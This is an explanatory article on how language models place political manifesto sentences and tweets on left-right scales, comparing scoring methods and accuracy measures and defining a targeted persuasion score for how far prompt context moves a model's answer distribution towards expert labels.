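# How language models place political sentences on a left-right scale, and how far the prompt changes the result

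## What does it mean to place a sentence on a left-right scale?

A left-right placement is a number for how far left or right a political text is. Political scientists use these numbers to compare parties and to track how a party moves between elections. For decades human readers assigned them, often sentence by sentence. Many researchers now ask in ordinary English for a score from a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. The score should ideally depend only on the text, but it can also depend on how the researcher words the request. Judging how much that matters requires knowing what the number measures.

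Placing a sentence on a left-right scale means judging how far left or right it is, as well as which side it is on. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) compare two sentences about work. One is from *Das Kapital*, where Marx likens capital to a vampire that lives by sucking living labour. The other is from the British Liberal Democrats' 2019 manifesto, which promises an independent review of how to set a genuine living wage. Both sentences take the workers' side, but Marx's is clearly much further left. Older statistical methods, which count words and ignore their meaning, struggle to detect this difference.

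The left-right scale has no agreed definition. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, cite a review that lists hundreds of definitions of "ideology", and argue that people manage in conversation because they settle the meaning as they talk. A language model also has to settle on a meaning if the prompt doesn't give one. When O'Hagan and Schein asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate a tweet about the climate crisis between −10 and +10, without explaining "left" or "right", it took the far left to mean systemic change and possibly hostility to capitalism, and placed the tweet at about −3 to −5. That interpretation was sensible, but a researcher who wants a particular meaning has to write it into the prompt.

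### Economic policy and social policy

A single left-right scale also combines opinions that need not go together. Someone can want high taxes and generous pensions and also want more prisons and less immigration. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, used separate scales for economic and social policy because these two describe party positions in many countries fairly well and independent expert surveys also measure them. The supplement to their study, *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2015), includes survey results that show why the separation is useful. In 2010 the experts put the British National Party, a far-right party, at 9.6 on economic policy, near the middle of a scale that runs to 20 on the right, and at 18.3 on social policy. They put the Conservatives at 15.8 and 12.4. The two scores average about 14 for each party, so the average hides how much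 the parties differ.

*Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2024) summarises what belongs on the economic and social policy scales, adapting instructions that Benoit and colleagues wrote for human readers. Economic policy covers tax, public spending and services, pensions and benefits, ownership, interest rates, the regulation of business, and relations between employers and unions. The left accepts high taxes to fund good public services, and favours public ownership, regulation and unions. The right accepts more limited services to keep taxes low, and favours private investment, light regulation and employers. Social policy covers crime and punishment, immigration and discrimination, and the state's role in personal moral choices such as abortion and euthanasia.

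Political scientists usually call the two ends of the social scale "liberal" and "conservative". In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on definitions and labelled examples that is central to this subject. They asked for "left" and "right" on both scales, so liberal counts as left and conservative as right.

Some sentences are easy to place. One manifesto sentence attributes the troubles of the National Health Service partly to rising demand and "government underfunding". This is a complaint that the state spends too little, and its expert score is 2 on a scale from 1 (extremely left) to 5 (extremely right). On social policy, the promise to "ensure that immigration policy is non-discriminatory in its application" also scores 2.

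Other sentences are hard to place. The supplement to *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* gives an economic example: "we must do all we can to make the public sector more efficient". A right-wing party may mean cuts by this, while a left-wing party may mean better hospitals for the same money. A social example is "Britain experiences less violent crime than many comparable countries". The sentence is about crime but states no policy, so a minister could use it to boast of tough policing and a reformer to argue against building prisons.

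A score of 3, the midpoint, can mean either a moderate position or no position. The crime sentence, which takes no position, has an expert score of 3, and so does a promise to leave the basic rate of income tax at 25 per cent, which is a definite policy. Some texts arguably should not be scored at all. When O'Hagan and Schein showed GPT-4 a tweet in which a politician only announced a run for reelection, the model gave no rating.

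### The British manifestos and their expert labels

In the Manifesto Project, the best-known collection of coded manifestos, a single expert assigns each sentence to one of 56 categories. Benoit and colleagues wanted a scheme that many readers could apply in the same way. Their readers first decided whether a sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither. They then placed each economic or social sentence on a five-point scale. The economic scale ran from "very left" through "neither left nor right" to "very right".

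The texts were the 18 manifestos of the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats for the six general elections from 1987 to 2010, which contain 18,263 sentences. The period was a good test because Labour moved sharply towards the centre between 1987 and 1997, and a sound method should detect that move. Between four and six experts read every sentence in its original order. Three of the study's authors and three senior doctoral students in politics at New York University read the 1987 and 1997 manifestos, while one author and four doctoral students from the same university read the other twelve. About a year later, experts read all the sentences again in random order. The two rounds produced more than 123,000 judgements, roughly seven per sentence. The "experts" in this literature are therefore a small group of academics, some of whom had designed the scheme they were applying.

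An expert label is a single score that combines the scores several experts gave a sentence. Nguyen and colleagues average these scores and round the result to the nearest whole number. They keep only sentences that at least three experts scored and whose scores are close together.

That last condition matters because the experts often disagreed. In the 1987 and 1997 manifestos, all six readers agreed on the policy area of only about 35 per cent of the 5,444 sentences. Agreement on position was moderate. The usual measure, kappa, is 1 when readers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Benoit and colleagues put it at roughly 0.56 when they counted only left, neutral and right, and at 0.41 on the full five-point scale.

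Some sentences are ambiguous. One that opens with "Make pensions fairer to women" could reasonably be classed as economic, because it concerns pensions, or as social, because it concerns unequal treatment of social groups. In the prompts of Nguyen and colleagues, it appears as a social sentence with a score of 2. Readers also differ in how often they choose "economic" and in how far to the right they score sentences overall. Knowing the author can also affect their scores. In a trial with 120 sentences, coders rated the same Conservative sentences as somewhat more right-wing when they knew that the Conservatives had written them. For this reason, Benoit and colleagues later showed readers sentences in random order, with two sentences of context on either side and no party name.

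Much of this noise cancels out over a whole manifesto. Benoit and colleagues combined the sentence scores into a position for each manifesto and compared the results with independent surveys of experts. The correlation was 0.91 for economic policy and a little over 0.8 for social policy, where 1 would be a perfect match. A single sentence has only about half a dozen readers, so the noise in its label does not cancel out in the same way. When a model's score for one sentence differs from the expert label, the label may be wrong.

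Even a reliable average describes the text, not the party's reputation. In 1997 the experts in the survey scored Labour at 10.3 on economic policy, well to the right of the Liberal Democrats at 5.8. The experts who read the two manifestos sentence by sentence placed Labour's manifesto to the left of the Liberal Democrats'.

### Prompts, definitions and answers

A prompt is the text a researcher gives a language model, here an instruction followed by the sentence to be scored. The scoring model is the language model that assigns the number. In a basic prompt, the researcher names the scale and its end points without further explanation. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues tell the model that it will see a sentence from a party manifesto, ask where the sentence stands from left to right "in terms of economic policy", and request a score between 1 and 5.

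Researchers can add a technical definition or labelled examples to the prompt. A technical definition spells out what counts as left or right on the issue, as the lists of taxes, unions and policing above do. It usually comes from a codebook, the manual that human coders work from. A labelled example is a sentence shown with its expert label. A prompt with several labelled examples is called few-shot, and Nguyen and colleagues used five. A prompt shift is the difference in a sentence's score when only the prompt changes.

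Before the model returns a number, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The probabilities it gives to the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 make up its answer distribution, and the most probable score is its top answer. In an invented example, a model gives 50 per cent to a score of 3 and 38 per cent to a score of 2, so its top answer is 3. When the researcher adds a definition, the figures become 45 and 43. The distribution has moved noticeably to the left, but the top answer is still 3, so anyone who records only the top answer will conclude that the definition had no effect.

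Most studies record only the top answer, and with some commercial models researchers can get little else. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) report in *JEV versus LLMs* that OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely pieces of text at each position for its model GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic, another large developer, returns no probabilities.

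### Placement, lean and persuasion

A left-right placement answers the question of where a text stands. People easily take it for an answer to something else.

Where a model places a sentence is a separate question from the model's own lean, which is a consistent left or right tendency in its statements or preferences. A model that gives a sentence in favour of tax cuts a 5 has classified the sentence as right-wing. That score doesn't show support for tax cuts, since a Labour-voting political scientist could give the same 5. Identifying lean takes other evidence, such as the model's answers to questions about its own opinions. Lean may affect placement, and O'Hagan and Schein list political slant among the reasons a critic might distrust such scores. But a model that places most sentences to the left of the expert labels may just be applying a different definition of "left".

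Whether a text persuades people is a separate question from where it sits on the scale. Marx's comparison of capital to a vampire is very far to the left, but it may never have converted anyone. The word "persuasive" can be confusing here because computer scientists have given it a second meaning. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) calls a context (text placed before a question) persuasive to the extent that it changes the model's answer distribution. Nguyen and colleagues use the word for how far a context moves that distribution towards a chosen target, which in their political experiment is the expert label.

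In that experiment, "persuasive" describes the prompt's effect on the scoring model. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the manifesto sentences would change a voter's mind. Researchers who study human persuasion look for changes in people's opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found that, among 3,160 participants, eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36.

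## How does a model turn a sentence into a score, and how accurate is it?

The simplest way to get a left-right placement from a language model is to ask for a number. Le Mens and Gallego do this for every sentence in a document and take the mean as the document's position, a method they call "asking and averaging". The method's scores for whole manifestos agree very closely with expert judgement. Its scores for single sentences are less certain, and the usual measure of agreement can be high even when errors are large.

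### Asking and averaging

To place a sentence such as the complaint about "government underfunding" of the National Health Service on economic policy, Le Mens and Gallego send the scoring model a basic prompt. It is much like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, but the answer must be a number between 0 ("extremely left") and 100 ("extremely right"). A separate prompt about social policy asks for a number between "extremely liberal" and "extremely conservative". The model must return only the number, in a fixed format that a program can read.

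The prompt also includes an instruction to answer "NA", for "not applicable", if the sentence does not refer to economic policy. Without this option, the model would have to score a sentence about, say, the party leader's childhood. Many such scores near 50 would pull every manifesto's overall score towards the centre.

A program then picks one answer from the model's answer distribution. It usually picks partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Le Mens and Gallego set it to 0, so the program always takes the most probable continuation, and they record that answer. Answers can still vary slightly at this setting. When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent identical requests to GPT-6 Luna twice at temperature 0, the two answers matched between 95.3 and 97.1 per cent of the time.

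In the last step, the program drops the sentences that received "NA" and averages the rest. If five sentences receive 20, 35, NA, 50 and 75, the position is (20 + 35 + 50 + 75) / 4, or 45. Every scored sentence has the same weight, so a manifesto with ten mild sentences about hospitals and one promise to nationalise the banks will come out as fairly mild, even though the promise is what most readers would remember.

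### Four tests

Le Mens and Gallego tested the method on four kinds of text with models available in mid-2024, and compared each set of results with a different benchmark.

The shortest texts were 899 tweets by members of the US Congress. The benchmark came from 597 US residents, who each rated thirty tweets on a left-right scale without seeing who had written them, giving each tweet about twenty ratings. The researchers also placed 98 US senators by averaging the scores of 100 tweets from each, and compared the results with a standard measure of how the senators had voted, which did not depend on anyone's reading of a text. For the 18 British manifestos, the benchmark was the positions that political scientists had worked out sentence by sentence.

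The remaining test used 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate about ending subsidies for coal mines. The speakers used ten languages, and the scale ran from "anti-subsidy" to "pro-subsidy" rather than left to right. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, had scored official translations of the speeches in six languages, and the benchmark was the average of those scores. The prompt was much longer than the others because it explained the debate and described both positions. Across the benchmarks, the best models reached correlations above 0.90.

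Only the tweets test how well models score single short texts. GPT-4o's scores for them had a correlation of 0.92 with the average human rating, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.90. GPT-4 could not have memorised the tweets, because they were newer than its training data, so its result is more reassuring in that respect. Llama 2 7B, a small and older model, had a correlation of only 0.18.

Le Mens and Gallego also compared the models with individual people. Across the tweets that GPT-4o scored and at least fifteen people had rated, the ratings of two randomly chosen people had a correlation of only 0.55. GPT-4o's scores predicted a person's ratings better than another person's ratings did, with a correlation of 0.70. That was about as good as the average rating of seven other people.

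The headline correlations are higher partly because the test combines tweets from both parties. GPT-4o's correlation fell to 0.68 among Democrats' tweets alone and to 0.66 among Republicans'. Some fall is inevitable because tweets from the same party differ less from one another, but a method can also score well overall mainly by telling the parties apart. Le Mens and Gallego trained BERT, an older kind of model, on about a million tweets to predict the party of each tweet's author. Although this training didn't directly teach BERT about left and right, its scores correlated 0.78 with the human ratings overall, compared with 0.44 and 0.56 within the parties.

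The other feature is the NA option, which let models leave tweets unscored. GPT-4o scored 557 of the 899 tweets, and GPT-4 Turbo, which had the highest correlation at 0.94, scored 469. The omissions were mostly sensible, since people had also marked many of those tweets as having no political content. The tweets GPT-4o scored had 18.7 human ratings on average, compared with 11.6 for those it skipped. Still, each model's correlation covers only the tweets it scored. Llama 3 8B's correlation of 0.80 covers 893 tweets, a harder set than those used for the models with higher correlations.

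The models returned a position for every tweet when Le Mens and Gallego asked a different question. They asked how typical each tweet was of the Republican Party, asked the same about the Democratic Party, and subtracted one answer from the other. The overall correlations were similar. However, the result measures resemblance to two American parties, which is a narrower idea than left and right.

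### Accuracy in 2026

In September 2026 Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the manifesto and speech tests with newer models. They gave the original prompts to two of them: GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-27B, which researchers can download and run themselves. The table shows how strongly each model's document positions correlated with the human benchmarks.

| Scoring model | Manifestos, economic policy | Manifestos, social policy | EU speeches, coal subsidies |
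|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 results) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.905 |

The newer models did not improve on GPT-4o on economic policy, where there was almost no room for improvement. Social policy is slightly harder for all three models. Noise in the benchmark probably doesn't explain this, because Le Mens and Gallego put the reliability of the experts' combined positions at 0.99 on both scales. However, with only 18 manifestos, a difference of two or three hundredths is based on very few cases.

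The speeches separate the models more clearly. Apart from GPT-4o, the models from 2024 had correlations between −0.52 and 0.86. A negative correlation means that a model tended to put the speeches in reverse order. Qwen3.8-27B now does better on the speeches than all the 2024 models except GPT-4o.

Scoring sentences has also become very cheap. At the discounted rate that Denney and DiGiuseppe report for GPT-6 Luna, scoring all 18,263 manifesto sentences on both scales costs about a third of a dollar. Le Mens and Gallego paid £1,626 for human ratings of 900 tweets and $1.50 for GPT-4's ratings.

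The manifestos and the experts' scores have been public for years, and newer models may have been trained on both, so the manifesto results warrant caution. The tweets are better evidence in this respect, at least for GPT-4.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation of 0.977 for manifestos does not mean that a model scores individual sentences with that accuracy. To see why, write the model's score for a sentence as

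s = t + b + e

Here t is the score the experts would give, b is an error that affects every sentence equally, and e is an error specific to this sentence. When a researcher averages the scores of many sentences, the values of e largely cancel. If they are independent and typically about 20 points in size, they add an error of only about 20 / √400 = 1 point to the average of 400 sentences. A model could be wrong by 20 points on a typical sentence and still place the manifesto accurately.

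The calculation is a little optimistic because errors on different sentences may have the same cause. For example, a model might read every promise of "efficiency" as a plan for cuts, and those errors would not cancel. Even so, good results for whole manifestos are weak evidence of how well a model handles single sentences. This matters for the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which concerns single sentences.

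Averaging does not reduce b. If a model puts every sentence 20 points too far left, the average for every manifesto will also be 20 points too far left. Correlation does not reveal this error, because it measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged.

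If experts place three manifestos at 30, 50 and 70, a model that places them at 10, 30 and 50 has a perfect correlation of 1 with the experts, even though it puts every manifesto 20 points too far left. So does a model that places them at 45, 50 and 55, even though it makes the parties look far more alike than they are.

Researchers still use correlation with good reason, because the scales often differ, as when a model answers from 0 to 100 and the experts used five points, and correlation works without converting one into the other. It is also enough for a researcher who only wants to know which of two parties is further left, and who can therefore ignore an error that affects both equally. But correlation alone can't show that a manifesto is left of centre, which requires b to be close to zero, or that two parties have halved the distance between them, which requires the model to stretch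 or squeeze the scale by the same amount over time.

The root mean squared error does reflect these errors. It is the square root of the average squared error, so 0 means perfect agreement. In the invented example, it is 20 for the model that is too far left and about 12 for the model that places the parties too close together.

Two models can rank texts almost equally well and still differ in how accurate their scores are. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, which compares ways of scoring political texts on three scales, none of them left-right. The scales measured how much fear of immigration a survey answer expresses, how negative a campaign advertisement is, and how far a member of Congress is "grandstanding" in a committee hearing instead of seeking information. On the advertisements, the rank correlation with the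 human benchmark, which compares only the order of the texts, was 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.89 for Llama-3.3-70B. But the root mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama.

### Bunched scores and the probability-weighted mean

Llama's large errors came from "heaping," Licht and colleagues' term for answers that bunch on a few numbers and leave the rest of the scale almost empty. Many models do this. When asked to rate the advertisements from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10, so such a scale is less fine-grained than it looks.

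Licht and colleagues suspect that scores cluster on round numbers because of the models' training, since round numbers are far more common in ordinary text. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about one million times. Different models' scores also cluster on different numbers, so their raw scores for the same texts often agreed only moderately, even when the models came from the same developer.

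When a model's scores bunch at a few values, texts that differ noticeably can receive the same score, and texts that differ slightly can receive scores that are far apart. One remedy is to replace the model's top answer with a probability-weighted mean, which multiplies each possible score by the probability the model gives it and adds up the results.

Suppose a model gives the scores 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.02, 0.38, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The top answer is 3, the exact midpoint of the scale. The probability-weighted mean is

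(1 × 0.02) + (2 × 0.38) + (3 × 0.40) + (4 × 0.15) + (5 × 0.05) = 2.83

The mean of 2.83 is slightly left of the midpoint because the model gives a score of 2 almost as much probability as a score of 3. If 0.03 of probability moved from 3 to 2, the mean would fall only to 2.80, but the top answer would drop from 3 to 2, exaggerating the change.

The model may also give some probability to answers that are not on the scale, such as "NA". The researcher then divides the probability-weighted sum of the scores by the total probability of the valid scores, which would be 0.9 if the five scores together have a probability of 0.9.

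Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some models split a two-digit number into two tokens. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score such as 47 then has no single probability, so Licht and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9. When they tried GPT-4o, OpenAI returned only the twenty most probable tokens, and this list typically lacked at least one of the nine scores for more than 90 per cent of texts. The missing scores have low probabilities, so leaving them out usually changes the mean only a little.

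A more serious problem is that some models put nearly all the probability on one answer. If a model gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.99 and a score of 2 a probability of 0.01, the weighted mean is 2.99, which is almost the same as taking the most likely score. This happened with Llama-3.3-70B, whose scores for the advertisements stayed bunched after weighting. GPT-6 Luna may have the same weakness. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked it which of two parties was further right, 74 per cent of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B.

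A mean can also hide a split between two different scores. For the ambiguous promise to make the public sector "more efficient", a model might reasonably assign a probability of 0.5 to a score of 2 and 0.5 to a score of 4. The mean is 3, the same as for a clearly moderate sentence. When the full distribution is available, its shape can distinguish the two cases.

Denney and DiGiuseppe's replication includes one test of probability-weighted scores on the British manifestos. It used JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer on a user-supplied list instead of writing text. JEV placed each sentence on nine levels from "extremely left" to "extremely right", and its weighted means gave manifesto positions that correlated 0.97 with the experts' on economic policy and 0.92 on social policy. GPT-6 Luna did slightly better without weighting, using only its top answer for each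 sentence. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of weighting. But the result is consistent with averaging, which already smooths out much of the bunching across hundreds of sentences, so weighting should help most when the researcher cares about one sentence.

### Comparing texts in pairs

Another way to avoid bunched numbers is pairwise comparison, in which the researcher shows the model two texts and asks which is further right. People often find this easier than choosing a number, because they don't have to decide what a 6 means and keep to that decision for hundreds of texts.

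A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into positions. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a position z and assumes that the probability of text i "beating" text j is

P(i beats j) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ))

The probability that text i wins is 0.5 if the two texts have the same position, about 0.73 if text i is one unit further right, and about 0.88 if it is two units further right. A computer searches for the positions that make the observed wins and losses most probable. A text that beats frequent winners will end up far to the right, but one that beats only frequent losers may not.

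The formula depends only on the difference between two positions, so adding 10 to every z would change none of the probabilities. This means a model's tendency to place every text too far left doesn't affect pairwise comparison, but it also means the method can't show where the centre is. It can put Labour's manifesto to the left of the Conservatives' and estimate the distance between them. To tell whether both are left of centre, the researcher needs a text whose position is already known.

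The number of possible pairs also grows very quickly. The sentences of the British manifestos make about 167 million pairs, so researchers compare only a sample. Denney and DiGiuseppe estimate that this usually takes about twenty times as many requests as rating each text once.

The order of the texts can also affect the answer. Licht and colleagues presented each pair in four ways, swapping the order of the texts and the labels "1" and "2", and averaged the results. In one of their examples, the probability the model assigned to the same text ranged from 0.30 to 0.996 across the four arrangements and averaged 0.69. A researcher who used only one arrangement could have recorded either near certainty about that text or a preference for the other text.

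Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated a large pairwise test of left-right position from a study by Di Leo and colleagues. In each comparison, the models saw only the names and countries of two European parties and chose the more right-wing one. Over eight election years, the resulting positions had an average correlation with expert placements of 0.844 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.755 for Qwen3.8-27B. Because the models had no text to read, the test measures what they had already learned about the parties, possibly including the expert placements. It is therefore weak evidence of how well pairwise comparison would work on sentences.

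### Which method works best?

Licht and colleagues tested the methods on their three scales. Pairwise comparison gave better results than recording the number a model returned. The probability-weighted mean matched or beat pairwise comparison at ranking texts and needed far fewer requests. For example, with Llama-3.3-70B and no labelled examples in the prompt, the rank correlations were 0.75 for weighted scores and 0.74 for pairwise comparison on fear of immigration, 0.89 and 0.83 on the advertisements, and 0.55 and 0.54 on grandstanding.

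The methods also differ in how accurately they recover the distances between texts. For the same model, pairwise comparison had the smaller root mean squared error on all three scales (0.18 against 0.30, 0.19 against 0.29, and 0.19 against 0.26), but with Qwen-2.5-32B it had the smaller error only on grandstanding. The benchmark may somewhat favour pairwise comparison, because Licht and colleagues built it by applying the Bradley-Terry model to human comparisons of the same pairs. The weighted mean looks like the better choice for a model that spreads its probabilities over several scores, but pairwise comparison may be worth the extra requests if distances matter and the model nearly always puts almost all its probability on one score.

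Researchers who already have human comparisons can also train a small model on them. On grandstanding, a small model that Licht and colleagues trained on all the available pairs reached a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with at best 0.66 from prompting a large model. The advantage was smaller or absent on the other two scales.

Many of Qwen-2.5-72B's apparent errors in ranking survey answers about immigration seem to have been errors in the human benchmark. Licht and colleagues picked out 60 pairs of answers that the model and the benchmark had ranked in clearly opposite orders. Four people, including two of the study's authors, compared the texts without knowing which ranking was the model's. The majority sided with the model on 41 pairs and with the benchmark on one, with no winner on the other 18. The four people often disagreed with one another, so the exact numbers should be treated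 with some caution.

### Scoring a whole document

All these methods score short texts, which lose the context of the full manifesto. Models can now read a whole manifesto at once, and Le Mens and Gallego tried putting each one into a single prompt. Compared with scoring sentences separately, this gave similar overall correlations on economic policy and lower ones on social policy, and it was worse at distinguishing between manifestos from the same party. GPT-4 Turbo returned no social score for two of the 18 manifestos. They suggest that scoring sentence by sentence may match the experts better partly because the experts also worked that way.

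Benoit and colleagues first ask a language model to summarise, in 300 to 400 English words, what a manifesto says about one issue. They then describe each point on a scale from 1 to 7 and ask for a score based only on the summary. A manifesto can run to more than 150 pages and give an issue only a sentence or two, but with a summary, the scoring model doesn't have to search the whole text. When Benoit and colleagues left out the summary, the results were substantially worse and the models answered "NA" far more often. The summaries also let researchers check what a score is based on when they can't read the manifesto's original language, such as Hungarian.

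Benoit and colleagues used the method to score 235 manifestos in 21 languages on six issues, including economic policy, social policy and immigration. For each manifesto and issue, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a summary, and each model then scored all three summaries, which gave nine scores. The researchers repeated the scoring with labelled examples in the prompt and averaged all 18 scores.

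The averages mostly correlated between 0.87 and 0.92 with surveys in which experts placed the same parties. The 0.977 for GPT-6 Luna is higher but not directly comparable, because the experts on the British manifestos scored the same sentences as the model, while surveys measure a party's reputation. To find out how high a correlation could reasonably go, Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split each country's survey experts into two random groups and compared the groups' averages. On most issues the two groups correlated at about 0.90, so the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

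The models differed most on whether a manifesto had a position at all. When a manifesto did not mention an issue, GPT-4o's summaries tended to include a position inferred from the party's general outlook. Claude's and Gemini's summaries more often noted only that the issue was missing, which led to an "NA". A researcher who wants few gaps in the data may prefer inferred positions, but some of the resulting scores will reflect the party's ideology more than the text.

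Benoit and colleagues also checked whether the models were relying on training data about a party instead of the summary. When they removed all party names from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again, the new scores correlated 0.99 with the old ones. Another check, which needed no experts, used the fact that a coalition's agreed policy should normally lie between the positions of its member parties. Across 23 coalition agreements, the models' scores met this expectation significantly more often than scores from traditional hand-coding on every issue except decentralisation.

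Decentralisation, or how much power should pass from national to regional and local government, was also the issue on which the models agreed least with the expert surveys. The experts spread the parties across the whole scale, while the models put nearly all the manifestos on the side that favours decentralisation. The difference seems to come from the manifestos rather than from a bias in the models, because the Manifesto Project's human coders had also found almost no sentences against decentralisation in them. Parties that prefer central control apparently avoid saying so in their manifestos, and the experts knew about their preference from other sources.

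## How can the pull of a prompt on a score be measured?

Researchers who add a technical definition or labelled examples to a basic prompt usually hope to bring the model's scores closer to the experts'. To check whether this worked, they need to know how far the scores moved and in which direction. Nguyen and colleagues designed the targeted persuasion score (TPS) to measure how much closer added context brings the model's answer distribution to a chosen target.

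### What the top answer misses

Comparing only the top answers under the two prompts misses any change in the scores that leaves the same answer on top. If a definition in the prompt helped slightly with every sentence, it would seem to affect only the few whose top scores were nearly tied.

A language model acting as a judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking the most probable verdict with averaging all the possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

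A researcher could compare the probability-weighted mean score under each prompt. The difference shows even small shifts and whether they go left or right. But the mean can miss an improvement because it can hide a split between two scores. If a definition in the prompt moves a model from giving 2 and 4 equal probability to giving all its probability to 3, the expert label, the mean stays at 3.

### Distance to a target

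TPS uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Imagine the probabilities as piles of earth standing at the points of the scale. The distance is the least work it takes to rearrange one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the cost of moving it. In symbols,

W(p, σ) = the smallest possible value of Σ γ(x, y) × c(x, y)

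Here p is the model's answer distribution and σ is the target distribution. The plan γ(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from score x to score y, and c(x, y) is the cost per unit moved. A valid plan accounts for all the probability p has at each score and produces exactly the probability σ has there.

The researcher chooses the cost function. For ratings, Nguyen and colleagues use an ordinal cost, which is the gap between two scores divided by the largest possible gap on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the cost between scores x and y is |x − y| / 4, so the cost per unit of probability is 0.25 for a move of one point and 1 for a move from one end of the scale to the other.

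The researcher also chooses the target. For a political sentence, it is a distribution with all its probability on the expert label. This makes the calculation much easier, because everything has to end up at one score and only one plan can achieve that. The probability p(x) at each score x moves to the label t, and the distance becomes

W = Σ p(x) × |x − t| / 4

W is the average distance, as a fraction of the scale's length, between the expert label and a score drawn at random according to the model's probabilities.

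TPS is the distance without the added context minus the distance with it:

TPS = W(p without context, σ) − W(p with context, σ)

The score is positive if the context moved the distribution closer to the target and negative if the context moved it further away.

The full Wasserstein calculation is needed only when the target is spread over several answers. For example, if half the experts gave a sentence a 2 and half gave it a 3, a researcher could use that split as the target instead of rounding the average. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) uses the same distance to compare models with survey respondents, with the full distribution of answers in each country as the target.

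### A worked example

Suppose the expert label is 2, and under the basic prompt the model gives the scores 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. The gaps from the label are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, so the distance is

(0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) / 4 = 1.10 / 4 = 0.275

The researcher adds a definition, and the probabilities become 0.05, 0.30, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.05. The distance is now 0.95 / 4 = 0.2375, and TPS is 0.275 − 0.2375 = 0.0375. The expected gap has therefore fallen by 0.0375 × 4 = 0.15 points on the scale. The most probable answer is still 3.

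Now suppose the researcher adds labelled examples instead, and the probabilities become 0.02, 0.13, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The distance rises to 0.3425 and TPS is −0.0675. The definition moved the distribution towards the label and the examples moved it away, but the top answer is 3 in both cases, so a researcher who recorded only top answers would conclude that neither had any effect.

The examples also show how TPS differs from a change in the mean. They move the mean 0.33 points to the right, from 3.00 to 3.33, but the expected gap grows by only 0.27 points. The difference comes from the 0.03 of probability that moved from a score of 1 to a score of 2, which shifts the mean to the right but brings the distribution closer to a label of 2.

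TPS therefore measures movement towards the experts, which may be left or right. To measure leftward movement instead, a researcher could set the target to 1 for every sentence. The distance would then be the mean minus 1, divided by 4, and TPS would be how far the mean moves left, divided by 4.

The highest possible TPS depends on where the model starts. In the example, TPS would reach its maximum of 0.275 if the context moved all the probability to 2, and its minimum of −0.475 if the context moved it all to 5. If the model already gives the expert label a probability of 1, no context can score above zero. A low average over many sentences may therefore mean that a definition has little effect or that the model was already close to the labels. It may also mean that large movements in opposite directions cancelled out, so the spread of the scores matters as well as their average.

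### Other versions and the older score

Nguyen and colleagues also define a simpler version, BasicTPS, for questions where every wrong answer is equally wrong. Every other answer is treated as a distance of 1 from the target, so the overall distance is the total probability of the other answers, and BasicTPS is the change in the target's probability. In the worked example, the definition raises the probability of a score of 2 from 0.20 to 0.30, so BasicTPS is 0.10.

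On a rating scale, BasicTPS loses information. If a context moved the 0.05 of probability on 5 to 3, BasicTPS would be zero because the probability of the label, 2, had not changed, while ordinal TPS would be 0.025. The two can also have opposite signs. Suppose a context moves 0.10 of probability from 3 to 2 and another 0.10 from 3 to 5. BasicTPS is 0.10, but ordinal TPS is −0.025, because the second shift moves probability twice as far from the label as the first moves it towards the label.

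When answers are in words, the distance between two answers can be based on their meaning, so that "lovely" is closer to "great" than to "meh". A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is a standard measure of how alike they are.

TPS replaced an earlier measure that has no target. The persuasion score in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the answer distributions with and without the context:

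KL = Σ p(x with context) × log [p(x with context) / p(x without context)]

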